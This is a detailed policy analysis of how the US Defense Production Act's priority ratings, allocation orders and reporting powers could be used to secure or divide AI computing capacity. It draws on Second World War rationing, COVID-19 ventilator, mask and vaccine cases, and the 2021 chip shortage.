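Ratings have no legal force outside the US, although the Defense Department has arrangements with 16 countries that let it request priority delivery from their companies. The eCFR's list of these countries includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A rated order could put a buyer first in line for the chips that Nvidia has or is about to receive, but it could not require a factory in Taiwan to make more.

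### Penalties and the displaced customer's loss

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime, punishable under section 103 of the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If the order also rests on the 1948 law behind the peacetime seizure power, the maximum prison term is three years. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives would take prison more seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that breaks the rules by accident may only receive a letter telling it how to correct the problem. If it ignores the letter, Commerce may treat the violation as wilful.

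A supplier that finds an order unusually harmful can ask Commerce for an exception. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the supplier must normally keep complying in the meantime. In the worked example, an appeal could easily take up much of the three-month rental.

The commercial customers in the example might lose far more than the price of the computing time. A developer that had to abandon a training run would normally consider suing the cloud company for breach of contract, but Section 707 of the Act blocks most such claims. Under the text quoted by Haynes Boone's lawyers, "No person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The regulation applies this protection even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a supplier has little reason to delay while its lawyers check whether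 the government was entitled to place it.

Section 707 protects the cloud company only from liability that results from complying with the order. If the company took 5,000 accelerators from its customers to fill an order for 3,000, it would struggle to show that taking the other 2,000 resulted from compliance. It is less clear whether the protection covers the company's choice of which customers to cut off, though it helps the company that the section includes acts resulting "indirectly" from compliance. The customers might still be able to stop paying for machines they no longer have, because a refund is not obviously "damages". Section 707 does not give them a claim against the government, whereas the owner of a seized cluster would be entitled to compensation.

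The protection would survive a lapse of the Act because section 707 has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. Rated contracts signed before a lapse also remain in force, so a cloud company could not return the accelerators to its commercial customers just because the Act had expired.

### How often agencies use ratings

Federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 1,000 a day, according to *Defense Production Act*, Russell's 2025 testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Nearly all supported military goods and services, such as aircraft and ship parts. The Department of Homeland Security placed only about 1,500, nearly half of them for disaster recovery supplies.

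The total is a rough estimate that Defense Department officials gave GAO, based on the number of prime contracts the department awarded each year. It therefore reflects how much the department buys, not how often a rating moved an order ahead of another customer's. It also probably omits most of the ratings that contractors passed on to their suppliers. If the department rates its contracts this routinely, some of its orders for computers and cloud services are probably rated too, and suppliers may never have had to delay another customer's order to fill them.

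GAO also found that government programme offices and companies with rated orders from the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services did not always understand that they had to pass the rating on. This would be a serious weakness in a supply chain as long as the one for AI servers. If a server maker leaves the rating off its order for chips, the chipmaker has no reason to treat the order as urgent, and neither do the chipmaker's suppliers. Both departments have since been teaching contractors and their own staff about the rules. Agencies also had trouble tracking their rated contracts during the pandemic, and in 2021 the White House budget office set up a way to collect the data.

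### Buying GPUs for a public cloud

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a policy paper for Vanderbilt University, proposes using the Act to build a government-owned cloud. It would first serve federal agencies and might later open to researchers and the public. Dodge aimed to weaken the few companies that dominate cloud computing. The government would buy GPUs under Title III, pay for them from the DPA Fund, and use a Title I rating to get them ahead of private buyers.

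Title III lets the President buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" to maintain or expand industrial capacity essential to national defense. Dodge argued that GPUs qualify as either. The military uses AI widely, and the government already treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. When Congress added critical infrastructure to the Act in 2003, it relied partly on the work of a commission that had explicitly named computing equipment. Dodge also pointed out that the Reagan administration had used the Act to fund research on machine intelligence.

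These arguments make a good case for buying GPUs for military work, or for a backup system that could keep essential services running after a cyberattack on a private cloud. They are much weaker for a cloud that gives start-ups cheaper computing time. The Act's definition of national defense does not include increasing competition, and a company challenging a rated order would cite Dodge's stated aim against the government. Dodge also argues that AI could help choose sites for wind and solar farms, but that would justify rating very little of a general-purpose cloud's hardware.

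Opponents would also have newer evidence, since the White House stopped treating data storage and data centres as critical technologies in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. That would not necessarily block the plan, because the Act's term "critical technology item" depends on what the President designates as essential to national defense, and GPUs might still qualify as an industrial resource.

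Title I requires the President to make two findings before the government can "control the general distribution" of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Department of the Interior explains in its rule that the findings are required only in that case. Dodge wrote that the President must first make them for GPUs, but an ordinary rated order for 5,000 GPUs does not control general distribution and so does not need them. The order does need an approved programme and an agency with rating authority. It would probably also need specific permission to buy production equipment, since the GPUs would be providing a cloud service. H.R. 7688, the pending bill to narrow Title I, would also require a declared emergency.

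The larger obstacle is money, because a rating gives the government's orders priority without lowering the price. Title III purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress, although the President can waive that limit in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall in national defense capability. The Fund can hold no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation, and it also has to pay for minerals, munitions and everything else the government supports under Title III. Dodge gave a price of up to $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. At that price, $50 million buys about 1,700 GPUs and $750 million buys 25,000, not including the cost of a building, networking, electricity or staff. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 70 times the computing capacity of those 25,000 GPUs.

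Renting would provide more GPUs for the same money in the short term. At $2 per GPU-hour, $750 million would pay for about 43,000 GPUs for a year, including the data centres and the power. The government would own nothing at the end, but it could start much sooner, and a DO rating would let it claim capacity that private customers had already booked.

Dodge recognised the shortage of money and recommended that Congress raise the limits and appropriate funds specifically for GPUs. If Congress did so, the government could buy the GPUs through ordinary procurement and would need a rating only if sellers could not deliver in time.

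## How allocation would divide a supply of compute

A priority rating helps a buyer only if most other orders do not have one. Once too many orders carry the top rating, the supplier has to queue them as it would unrated orders. The US government ran into this problem with metals during the Second World War, and eventually solved it through allocation, which means deciding in advance how much each user can have. Section 101 of the DPA lets the President allocate chips, computing services and data centres.

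### Too many urgent orders

Early in the war, officials graded military contracts A, B or C, with ten numbered levels under each letter, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains that the grades crept upwards because an official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it arrived late, and contractors who rated orders to their own suppliers had the same incentive. By November 1941 the A-1 rating meant so little that the government split it into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. It later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Even the atomic bomb project had to keep up with what its official history, the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, calls "the gradual inflation of priorities".

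In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board and gave it all his powers over industry and raw materials, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the war. The board calculated that the armed services and other agencies planned about $60 billion of purchases that year, but it thought industry could produce only about $40 billion. No system of ratings could close that gap, because ratings set the order in which buyers are supplied without reducing the total they plan to buy.

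Another part of the same history, *Full Tide of War*, describes the results. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, and possibly hundreds, shut down briefly because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy could get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed at once. The DPAS still uses dates to settle conflicts between orders of equal rank, so it could produce the same result if several agencies put DO ratings on orders for the same accelerators.

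### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board first tried to decide how much material each factory should get, under the Production Requirements Plan. The plan became compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942, but the board had too few staff to run it, and the Army disliked it. On 2 November the board announced a simpler replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that a factory with a limited supply of these metals would have to limit its demand for everything else.

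The plan worked in five steps:

1. Contractors counted the metal in each product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told them to list the weight of each metal they needed, including scrap, and how long before completion it had to arrive.
2. "Claimant agencies" used these lists to work out their total needs. There were seven at first, including the War and Navy Departments and an Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
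3. A committee of the board compared the claims with the expected supply and allotted each agency a quantity of each metal for the next three months.
4. The agencies cut their programmes to fit, then divided their metal among their main contractors, who passed some of it on to subcontractors.
5. Each contractor put an allotment number on its orders for metal. The number worked as a ration ticket, which the mills honoured.

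Companies that sold standard products to many customers got their metal directly from the board. Anyone who cheated faced up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which are still the maximum penalties under the DPA.

In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of about 15.4 million. The agencies had good reason to exaggerate, since they knew the board would cut their requests. The board allotted 16.9 million, more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. But in the previous quarter the agencies had passed on to contractors only 93% of the carbon steel they received.

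Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute the view of many historians that the plan caused the enormous rise in American arms production. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in total output sped up just after Pearl Harbor and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no break when the plan began. The metals were no longer very scarce by then, which would explain why agencies left some of their allotments unused.

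This is good evidence that the rationing itself did not cause the boom, but weaker evidence about the planning that came before it. In the autumn of 1942 the board pressed the armed services to cut their programmes to what industry could produce, and the Army reduced its 1942 programme from $40 billion to $31 billion in ten weeks. *Full Tide of War* treats these cuts as the step that made every other control workable. The plan also missed some shortages. A shipbuilder could have plenty of steel and still be waiting for valves, so in 1943 the board also began to control the delivery schedules of important components. Officials who rationed accelerators could likewise face shortages of memory chips or networking equipment.

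The government revived the Controlled Materials Plan in July 1951, during the Korean War, for the same three metals, this time under the new Defense Production Act. The National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, ran the plan until mid-1953, when Congress cut back the government's control over civilian supplies.

### What section 101 allows

Under section 101(a) of the Act, the President may allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to ..." as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* grants this power and the priority power in the same sentence.

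Under section 101(b), the President may use either power "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after making two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disruption severe enough "to create appreciable hardship".

The statute requires the findings only for control of the civilian market. Section 101(c), which grants a separate power over energy supplies, supports this reading. There Congress required findings both for controlling distribution and "to require priority performance of contracts or orders", which shows that it could Restrict ratings explicitly when it intended to. Summaries of the Act are often unclear about this limit. The Congressional Research Service's overview of H.R. 7688, for example, reads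 as though the President needed the findings before using any Title I power.

The history of section 101(b) supports the same conclusion. Congress added the section in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953, while ending Korean War controls. It wanted to keep the powers for defence production and generally give up control of the civilian market, except in serious shortages. A plan to divide the country's whole supply of accelerators among all buyers would therefore need findings, but an order reserving some for the armed forces would not.

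The law is less clear if the government allocates computing time instead of chips. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but not to the limit in section 101(b), which mentions only "material". The government could therefore argue that it may control the general distribution of cloud computing without making any findings. A cloud company could reply that the Act's definition of "materials" includes services ancillary to the use of a product, and that renting out a chip is such a service. The Commerce Department has been cautious on this point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) adds the words "or service" in brackets when it describes the findings, although the rule itself refers only to a material.

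### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The Commerce Department can allocate a supply only if ratings would not secure enough for national defense, or would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* requires it to first write a plan covering the quantities, suppliers, dates and likely effect on civilian buyers. If the plan would control the general distribution of a material, the Commerce Secretary must make the two findings in writing and the President must approve them. The department can then use three kinds of order.

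| Order | What it does | Possible use for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet | A cloud company keeps a fifth of its accelerators free for next quarter's military orders |
| Directive | Makes a company do something or stop doing it | A chipmaker switches some production from gaming chips to AI accelerators |
| Allotment | Sets the maximum quantity for a particular use | A defence programme may use up to 60 million accelerator-hours |

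A set-aside is useful when the government knows a need is coming but does not yet know which agency will place the order. But some of the reserved machines may stand idle, and the allocation rules do not provide payment for idle time. A directive is the most flexible of the three. It can even forbid a particular use of a facility, so the government could argue that a directive can serve as a halt order.

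A company must accept every allocation order and may not raise its prices or change its terms because of one. If it cannot comply fully, it must tell the department immediately and do as much as it can. The department can address an order to a whole class of companies by publishing it in the Federal Register, so it could reach every cloud provider without having a complete list of them.

The department must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The Act also entitles small businesses to a fair share of an allocated material where practicable, which would help AI start-ups that cannot outbid larger firms. The department may not ration at the retail level. This rule would probably protect someone with a chatbot subscription, but a firm that rents 5,000 accelerators would be unlikely to count as a retail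 customer.

Officials would have little experience to draw on. In 2014 the department reported that it had not used its allocation power in decades, and the best-known recent example is an order on medical supplies that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued in 2020.

### Dividing 200 million accelerator-hours

Suppose a cyberattack has destroyed several large data centres, and the department decides to allocate 100,000 accelerators that remain at other cloud companies. Over 90 days, the machines could provide 216 million accelerator-hours. Repairs and gaps between jobs take up 16 million, which leaves 200 million to divide.

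Four groups of users ask for a total of 280 million hours. Officials review the requests, as the War Production Board did. The simplest alternative, giving every group 71% of its request, would reward whoever exaggerated most. Officials find that 20 million of the hours requested for defence are for a project whose data will not be ready until the following quarter. Health agencies are tracking an epidemic and need their full amount. Commercial and research users share what is left.

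| Users | Requested (million hours) | Equal percentage cut | After review | Share of request received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 80 | 57.1 | 60 | 75% |
| Health | 30 | 21.4 | 30 | 100% |
| Commercial | 140 | 100.0 | 90 | 64% |
| Research | 30 | 21.4 | 20 | 67% |
| **Total** | **280** | **200** | **200** | **71%** |

The allocations in the first two rows are easier to justify legally than those in the last two. The department could set aside 90 million hours for rated defence and health orders and let the cloud companies sell the other 110 million to anyone. If it also divided those 110 million between commercial and research users, it would be controlling the civilian market. It would then need the findings in section 101(b), unless it successfully argued that computing time is not a "material". It would also have to connect each use to national defense, which is hard for most university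 research and many commercial products.

Reviewing requests for compute would be harder than reviewing requests for steel was in 1942. An engineer could calculate how much steel a tank needed, so an agency that asked for too much risked being caught. A developer can usually improve an AI model by training it for longer, so there is no comparable figure for the compute a model needs, and every claimant could truthfully say that it would make good use of more computing time.

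### Why compute is harder to ration than steel

A contractor that received its steel a month early in 1943 could keep it until it was needed, but an accelerator-hour is lost if nobody uses it. If the four groups left 6.8% of their hours unused, the same proportion of carbon steel that agencies failed to pass on in the third quarter of 1943, they would waste 13.6 million hours. That is equivalent to leaving 6,300 accelerators idle for the whole 90 days. To avoid this, the department would have to let cloud companies resell unclaimed hours within days or even minutes, probably at a discount to users whose work can wait.

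A quarterly total also doesn't specify when the hours are used. Defence could use its 60 million hours by running about 28,000 accelerators all quarter or 83,000 for 30 days. The second option would push almost everyone else off the machines for a month, including the health agencies in the middle of an epidemic. The department would therefore have to give each group a schedule as well as a total.

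Chips also differ from one another more than tons of steel do, although metal was not perfectly interchangeable either. The War Production Board kept separate accounts for carbon and alloy steel, and the official in charge of aircraft production reportedly complained that his aluminium came in the wrong shapes. A program may not run at all on the wrong type of AI chip. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes before it works on Google's, and a large model may not fit in an older chip's memory. The department could measure the total supply in H100-equivalents, but it would have to allot specific types of chip.

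Location matters most for training. Research's 20 million hours come to about 9,300 accelerators for the quarter. If these were spread over ten data centres, they could easily run hundreds of small experiments, but they would be much less useful for training one large model, because distance between chips slows training. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they need fast connections and suitable software. A steel mill could send its product to the shipyard by rail, but to give a research team 9,300 accelerators in one place, the department might have to move other customers out of a particular building.

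The department could therefore let inference and small experiments draw on a general pool of computing hours, much as factories drew on the supply of steel, but it would do better to allocate a named cluster for fixed dates to a large training run. The Act allows this because it covers "facilities" as well as services.

### Concentrating compute in one developer

A government could also use allocation to give most of the compute to a single company. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes this in one of its two endings. The President uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing the leader, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

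That would be difficult in the real market. At the end of 2025 the five largest developers together used less than a third of the world's AI compute, so giving one of them everything the other four used would still leave it well short of half. To bring it to half, the government would also have to take a great deal of compute from the cloud companies' other customers, or from abroad.

The Act is also a poor basis for a forced sale. The government's power to requisition equipment under it ended in 1953, and a company can refuse a rated order for something it does not sell. A directive would work better, because it could require cloud companies to divert the use of their machines to OpenBrain without changing who owns them. The other developers would object that they were giving up a disproportionate share of the market, which the regulation forbids. But the Commerce Department wrote that rule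 and could change it, and the statute has no equivalent protection for large companies.

The developers would have a stronger case under section 101(b) and the major questions doctrine. A President who reorganised an entire industry around one company would find it hard to deny that he was controlling the civilian market. He would have to show that the armed forces could not get the computing they needed by less disruptive means, such as rated orders with several developers. A court might defer to him on that point in a real crisis, especially if a foreign rival were close behind.

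### The Act's expiry and H.R. 7688

In September 2026, President Trump said the government could already deal with threats from AI under the DPA and other national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). At that point, the priority and allocation powers were due to expire in less than three months.

Congress renewed the Act for five years in 2014 and for six years the next time. Since the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, Congress has passed only short extensions. The first ran to 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation act then extended it to 30 September, the Congressional Research Service reports. The House passed the current stopgap, which runs to 11 December 2026, by 370 votes to 48, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026).

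Without another extension, the government could not issue new allocation orders under section 101(a) after that date. The separate power over energy supplies in section 101(c) would survive. It is uncertain whether an allocation already in progress would continue. Rated contracts remain in force during a lapse, but an allotment is a government order, not a contract, so a cloud company could argue that the allotment ended with the Act.

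H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The bill's requirement of a declared emergency might be only a small obstacle to a President who wanted to allocate compute, because he could declare a national emergency over AI himself. The bill could affect everyday military purchasing more, because almost all rated orders support ordinary defence contracts, and the Defense Department would have to connect those orders to a declared emergency or rely on another statute.

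The bill would also raise the limit on the DPA Fund to $2 billion, enough to buy about 67,000 GPUs at $30,000 each. It would let the government make large Title III purchases without a separate act of Congress.

In August 2026 the bill still had no counterpart in the Senate. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Congress renewed the Act through a defence authorisation act in December 2025, and could put some or all of the bill into the next one. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the same method to renew a cybersecurity law that also expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

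## The pandemic and the chip shortage

The COVID-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that accompanied it provide the best recent evidence of how these powers work. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that federal agencies put priority ratings on 73 contracts and orders for medical supplies, vaccines, treatments and tests between March 2020 and September 2021. The government also issued a rare allocation order. When carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, the government chose to ask companies for data instead.

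### The General Motors ventilators

In March 2020 officials feared that the country would run out of ventilators. General Motors had never made one, but it had spare factory space, and a smaller company, Ventec Life Systems, had a working design. The two companies held their first conference calls on 17 and 18 March, according to General Motors (2020).

In his *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), issued on 27 March, President Trump told the Health Secretary to "use any and all authority available under the Act" to make GM accept ventilator contracts and perform them before other work. His *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020) said that the talks had been productive, but that "GM was wasting time". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020) reported that the company was by then within weeks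 of starting production.

The memorandum left the quantity and price open. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set both in a rated contract, announced on 8 April, for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. According to the trade magazine Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, the Department of Veterans Affairs had paid a distributor $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, so the government does not seem to have paid extra for speed. CBS 58's *HHS to work with GM under Defense Production Act* reported that the contract required 6,132 machines by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. The first reached hospitals in the Chicago area in April. GM delivered the last on 31 August and handed control of the ventilator operation in Kokomo, Indiana, to Ventec.

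The presidential order probably made less difference than its publicity suggested. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had already said it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government required it to. HHS's rules, like the DPAS, also let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, so GM might have had grounds to refuse if it had been unwilling. The rating was more useful with GM's suppliers, because GM could use it to get parts ahead of other buyers. Trump's pressure may also have brought the contract forward, though there is no way to tell by how much.

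In total, HHS rated nine contracts for about 181,000 ventilators, as Russell reported for GAO in November 2020. Ford, working with General Electric, made 50,000 of them under a $336 million contract, according to Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020). HHS later reduced two of the contracts because demand had fallen. GM converted a car-parts plant within weeks, but only a fifth of its ventilators were due by 1 June, after the first wave had peaked.

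### Holding back masks

On 3 April 2020 Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. FEMA's allocation order followed a week later. Customs officers held certain shipments of respirators, masks and gloves at the border while FEMA decided whether to let them leave, return them for domestic use or buy them with a rated order. Trump had already found that protective equipment met the conditions in section 101(b) of the DPA for controlling the civilian market.

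Agencies issued no other allocation order between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. FEMA officials told Russell that the US had previously used such orders only for raw materials, not for finished products. HHS also used the authority to make two American companies sell it face masks they had imported. The order expired in June 2021.

The order's effect is hard to judge, because shortages continued for months. In September 2020 FEMA still had open requests for more than 2.7 million medical N95 respirators (masks that filter out fine particles) and 149 million nitrile gloves. Foreign factories made almost all the nitrile gloves Americans used, so limiting exports could do little to relieve the glove shortage.

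The government had more success with an American company's foreign factories. In April 2020 it used the Act to make 3M ship 167 million N95s to the US from its plants in China. A priority rating has no legal force in China, but the government could put pressure on 3M because its headquarters are in Minnesota. A President could do the same to an American cloud company with data centres abroad, unless the host country objected.

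Too many urgent orders for respirators and ventilators soon competed for the same material, a problem wartime planners had also faced. Both products need meltblown fabric, a fine plastic mesh that filters air. An HHS official told GAO that at one point more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy it. HHS worked with the companies to find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric, and agencies began meeting before they approved a new rating to discuss how it might affect a supply chain.

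### What ratings did for vaccine makers

Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the Defense Department and HHS, combined ratings with a lot of money. In 2020 it signed contracts with the developers of six vaccines, each for at least 100 million doses. It paid five of the developers as they reached milestones, before regulators had authorised any vaccine. Moderna, which had never manufactured a product commercially, got $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if it won emergency authorisation by the end of January 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Moderna could therefore set up its supply chain while its trials were running.

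The ratings were all at the lower DO level. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led the programme's manufacturing work, told the military news service DVIDS that they gave manufacturers "'head-of-the-line' privileges". Vaccine companies told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had once shipped within a week. DO orders rank equally, so someone still had to choose between the vaccines. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022) cites the head of MilliporeSigma, a large supplier, who spoke almost daily with "colonels and majors" and the drug companies about these trade-offs.

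By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied 103 million vaccine doses, and the US was the first economy outside China to pass 100 million. Bown attributes this at least partly to the early investments, including those under rated contracts.

Pfizer's experience helps a little to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the money. In July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses at $19.50 each but refused a priority rating. The government would pay only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, a week before Moderna's. But Pfizer had trouble getting supplies, perhaps because suppliers were filling its rated competitors' orders first, and its chief executive asked the government for help. A new contract on 22 December included a DO rating.

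Pfizer developed a vaccine without a rating, but found it harder to expand production when its competitors had ratings and it did not. The comparison with Moderna is imperfect because Pfizer was much larger and used its own plants. Still, an AI developer outside a government programme could face the same difficulty if its rivals' orders for servers carried ratings.

The December rating did not cover everything Pfizer needed, so in February 2021 the Biden administration extended it to filling pumps and filtration units. These needed specific permission because they are production equipment, and a cloud company's accelerators would need it for the same reason.

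Most of the company representatives GAO interviewed said the ratings had sped up deliveries and helped vaccine development. They had all benefited from the ratings, though, and GAO cautioned that its small sample did not represent the industry. Any harm to everyone else is harder to establish. FEMA officials told Russell that agencies cannot see whether a company had to move unrated orders to make room for a rated one.

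GAO was more critical of the agencies' preparation. HHS's contracting staff had little experience with the Act, and FEMA's DPA office began the pandemic with four full-time employees. In November 2020 GAO recommended that HHS work out how it would use the Act to secure future medical supplies. HHS agreed but had not done so by December 2021.

### Patients and foreign factories

Catalent, a contract manufacturer, filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson at its plants in Indiana. It also filled vials of Tepezza, then the only drug approved in the US for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020 Catalent cancelled Tepezza's production slots to make room for rated vaccine orders. About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*.

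*Applying the Defense Production Act to Pharmaceuticals* (Smith, 2021) cites an investor who thought that a few hours of the plant's time would have been enough to meet demand for the drug. This is weak evidence, but if the estimate was even roughly right, officials could have spared these patients by granting a short exception, with almost no delay to the vaccines. Nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke because of the vaccine ratings. The government could easily overlook a cloud company's small customers in the same way. A hospital that uses 50 accelerators might lose them to an order for 5,000 because nobody checked who else was using them.

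Foreign manufacturers complained too. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the US of an "export embargo" on supplies. Bown found no such ban, but American vaccine plants had first claim on materials that manufacturers everywhere needed. In June the government removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines American regulators had not authorised. The logistics news site FreightWaves doubted that this would help much, since the supplies were scarce.

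The American lead in production did not last. By the end of 2021 plants in the European Union had made more than 2.5 billion doses and India 1.6 billion, while the US had made about 1 billion. Part of the reason was contamination at a plant in Maryland, which had to close for four months. Bown suspects that the Act contributed in two ways:

- Suppliers could not charge more for rated orders. If they expected the ratings to last, they had less reason to invest in new capacity.
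- The government owned the first doses made in the US, and companies did not know when it would let them export. Pfizer and Moderna both expanded more in Europe.

Bown did not measure either effect, but the second is easier to believe because it fits where the companies built. Cloud companies might likewise build their next data centres outside the United States if they expected Washington to keep claiming their American machines.

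### The 2021 chip shortage

The Commerce Department said that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, and that some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. Most carmakers were waiting for cheap, older types of chips. In September 2021 the department asked chipmakers and their customers around the world about their inventories, production capacity and backlogs. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel answers, and the Defense Production Act's power to survey industry gave her a way to do so.

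The department received 164 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government Survey*. When it published the findings in January 2022, it was still pursuing companies that had not replied or had left too much out.

The most widely reported finding in the Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* was that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. With so few chips in reserve, a car factory might have to close if an overseas supplier shut down for two or three weeks. The figure came from 25 chip users, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and covered only the 160 products that companies found hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022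 as Inventories Dip*. It therefore does not show how many chips the average manufacturer had.

Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Chip factories, which need some downtime for maintenance, had been running at over 90% of capacity since the spring of 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reported that the department found no evidence of hoarding. The main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips.

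The department did not use ratings to steer chips to carmakers. Its summary of the survey results does not discuss the option and says only that the private sector was "best positioned" to deal with the immediate shortage. But the results suggest a good practical reason. There was no hidden stockpile to release and very little idle capacity, so every extra chip for a car would have come from another customer. Some of those customers made medical devices and broadband equipment, which needed many of the same kinds of chip.

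There were legal obstacles as well. Family cars would have been hard to fit into an approved national defense programme, and dividing the civilian chip supply among industries would have required the findings in section 101(b). Many of the chips also came from factories abroad. The European Union, which had the same shortage, later gave itself emergency powers over chip orders.

The administration instead brought chipmakers and their customers together, tracked COVID-related factory closures abroad and asked Congress for $52 billion to support domestic production. Ford and GM made their own agreements with chip producers. The industry was already spending about $150 billion a year on new capacity, but the department expected none of the new investments it described to start production before the second half of 2022.

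### Moving supply and adding to it

A priority rating on compute would face the same limit. It could move accelerators from one customer to another, but it could not get a new chip factory built in time for the emergency. Compute would be easier to transfer than car chips were. A microcontroller designed for one part of a car may be useless in another product, whereas a cloud company can often reassign accelerators from a bank to a hospital the same day, if the hospital's software runs on them.

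Some pandemic evidence supports the more optimistic view that ratings raise output when the government combines them with a firm commitment to buy. American production of N95 respirators grew from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Agencies had placed rated orders for more than 800 million, so manufacturers could expand knowing they had a customer. Ventec's monthly ventilator production rose 80-fold. GAO interviewed six companies that had received federal money to expand. Five said it let them grow faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have made the investment without it.

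N95 output rose, but the ratings probably explain only a small part of the increase. Four federally funded projects added just over 50 million N95s a month, about a fifth of the increase, and manufacturers also invested their own money. GAO counted 60 federally funded projects to expand the production of medical supplies, worth $3.1 billion, and only six, worth about $200 million, used the DPA. The Hudson Institute found few studies of whether DPA spending adds lasting capacity in any industry.

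The quickest gains also came from factories that already existed. Respirator makers that had mainly supplied construction and mining switched to hospitals, and carmakers had idle plants. New production lines took much longer. By September 2021 companies had finished 19 of the 60 projects, and they expected the last 12 to take until as late as September 2024. Advanced chip factories are harder to build than glove factories. There is also no obvious idle plant to convert, because Nvidia's suppliers already have more orders than they can fill.

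Purchase commitments could still help expand the supply of compute over several years. Vaccine suppliers hesitated to build capacity that might stand empty after the pandemic, and a memory chip maker might similarly hesitate to build a factory if it feared that the AI boom would end before the factory paid for itself. A government promise to buy part of the output could persuade the company to build. But an agency that needed the chips within three months would still have to take them from someone else.

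## Compelled reports on AI training

Officials need to know who has computing capacity before they can take it. Section 705 of the DPA lets the President demand this kind of information from companies, and in 2024 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on the models they were training. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order requiring those reports, but section 705 remains in force.

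### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President demand reports from companies, require them to keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

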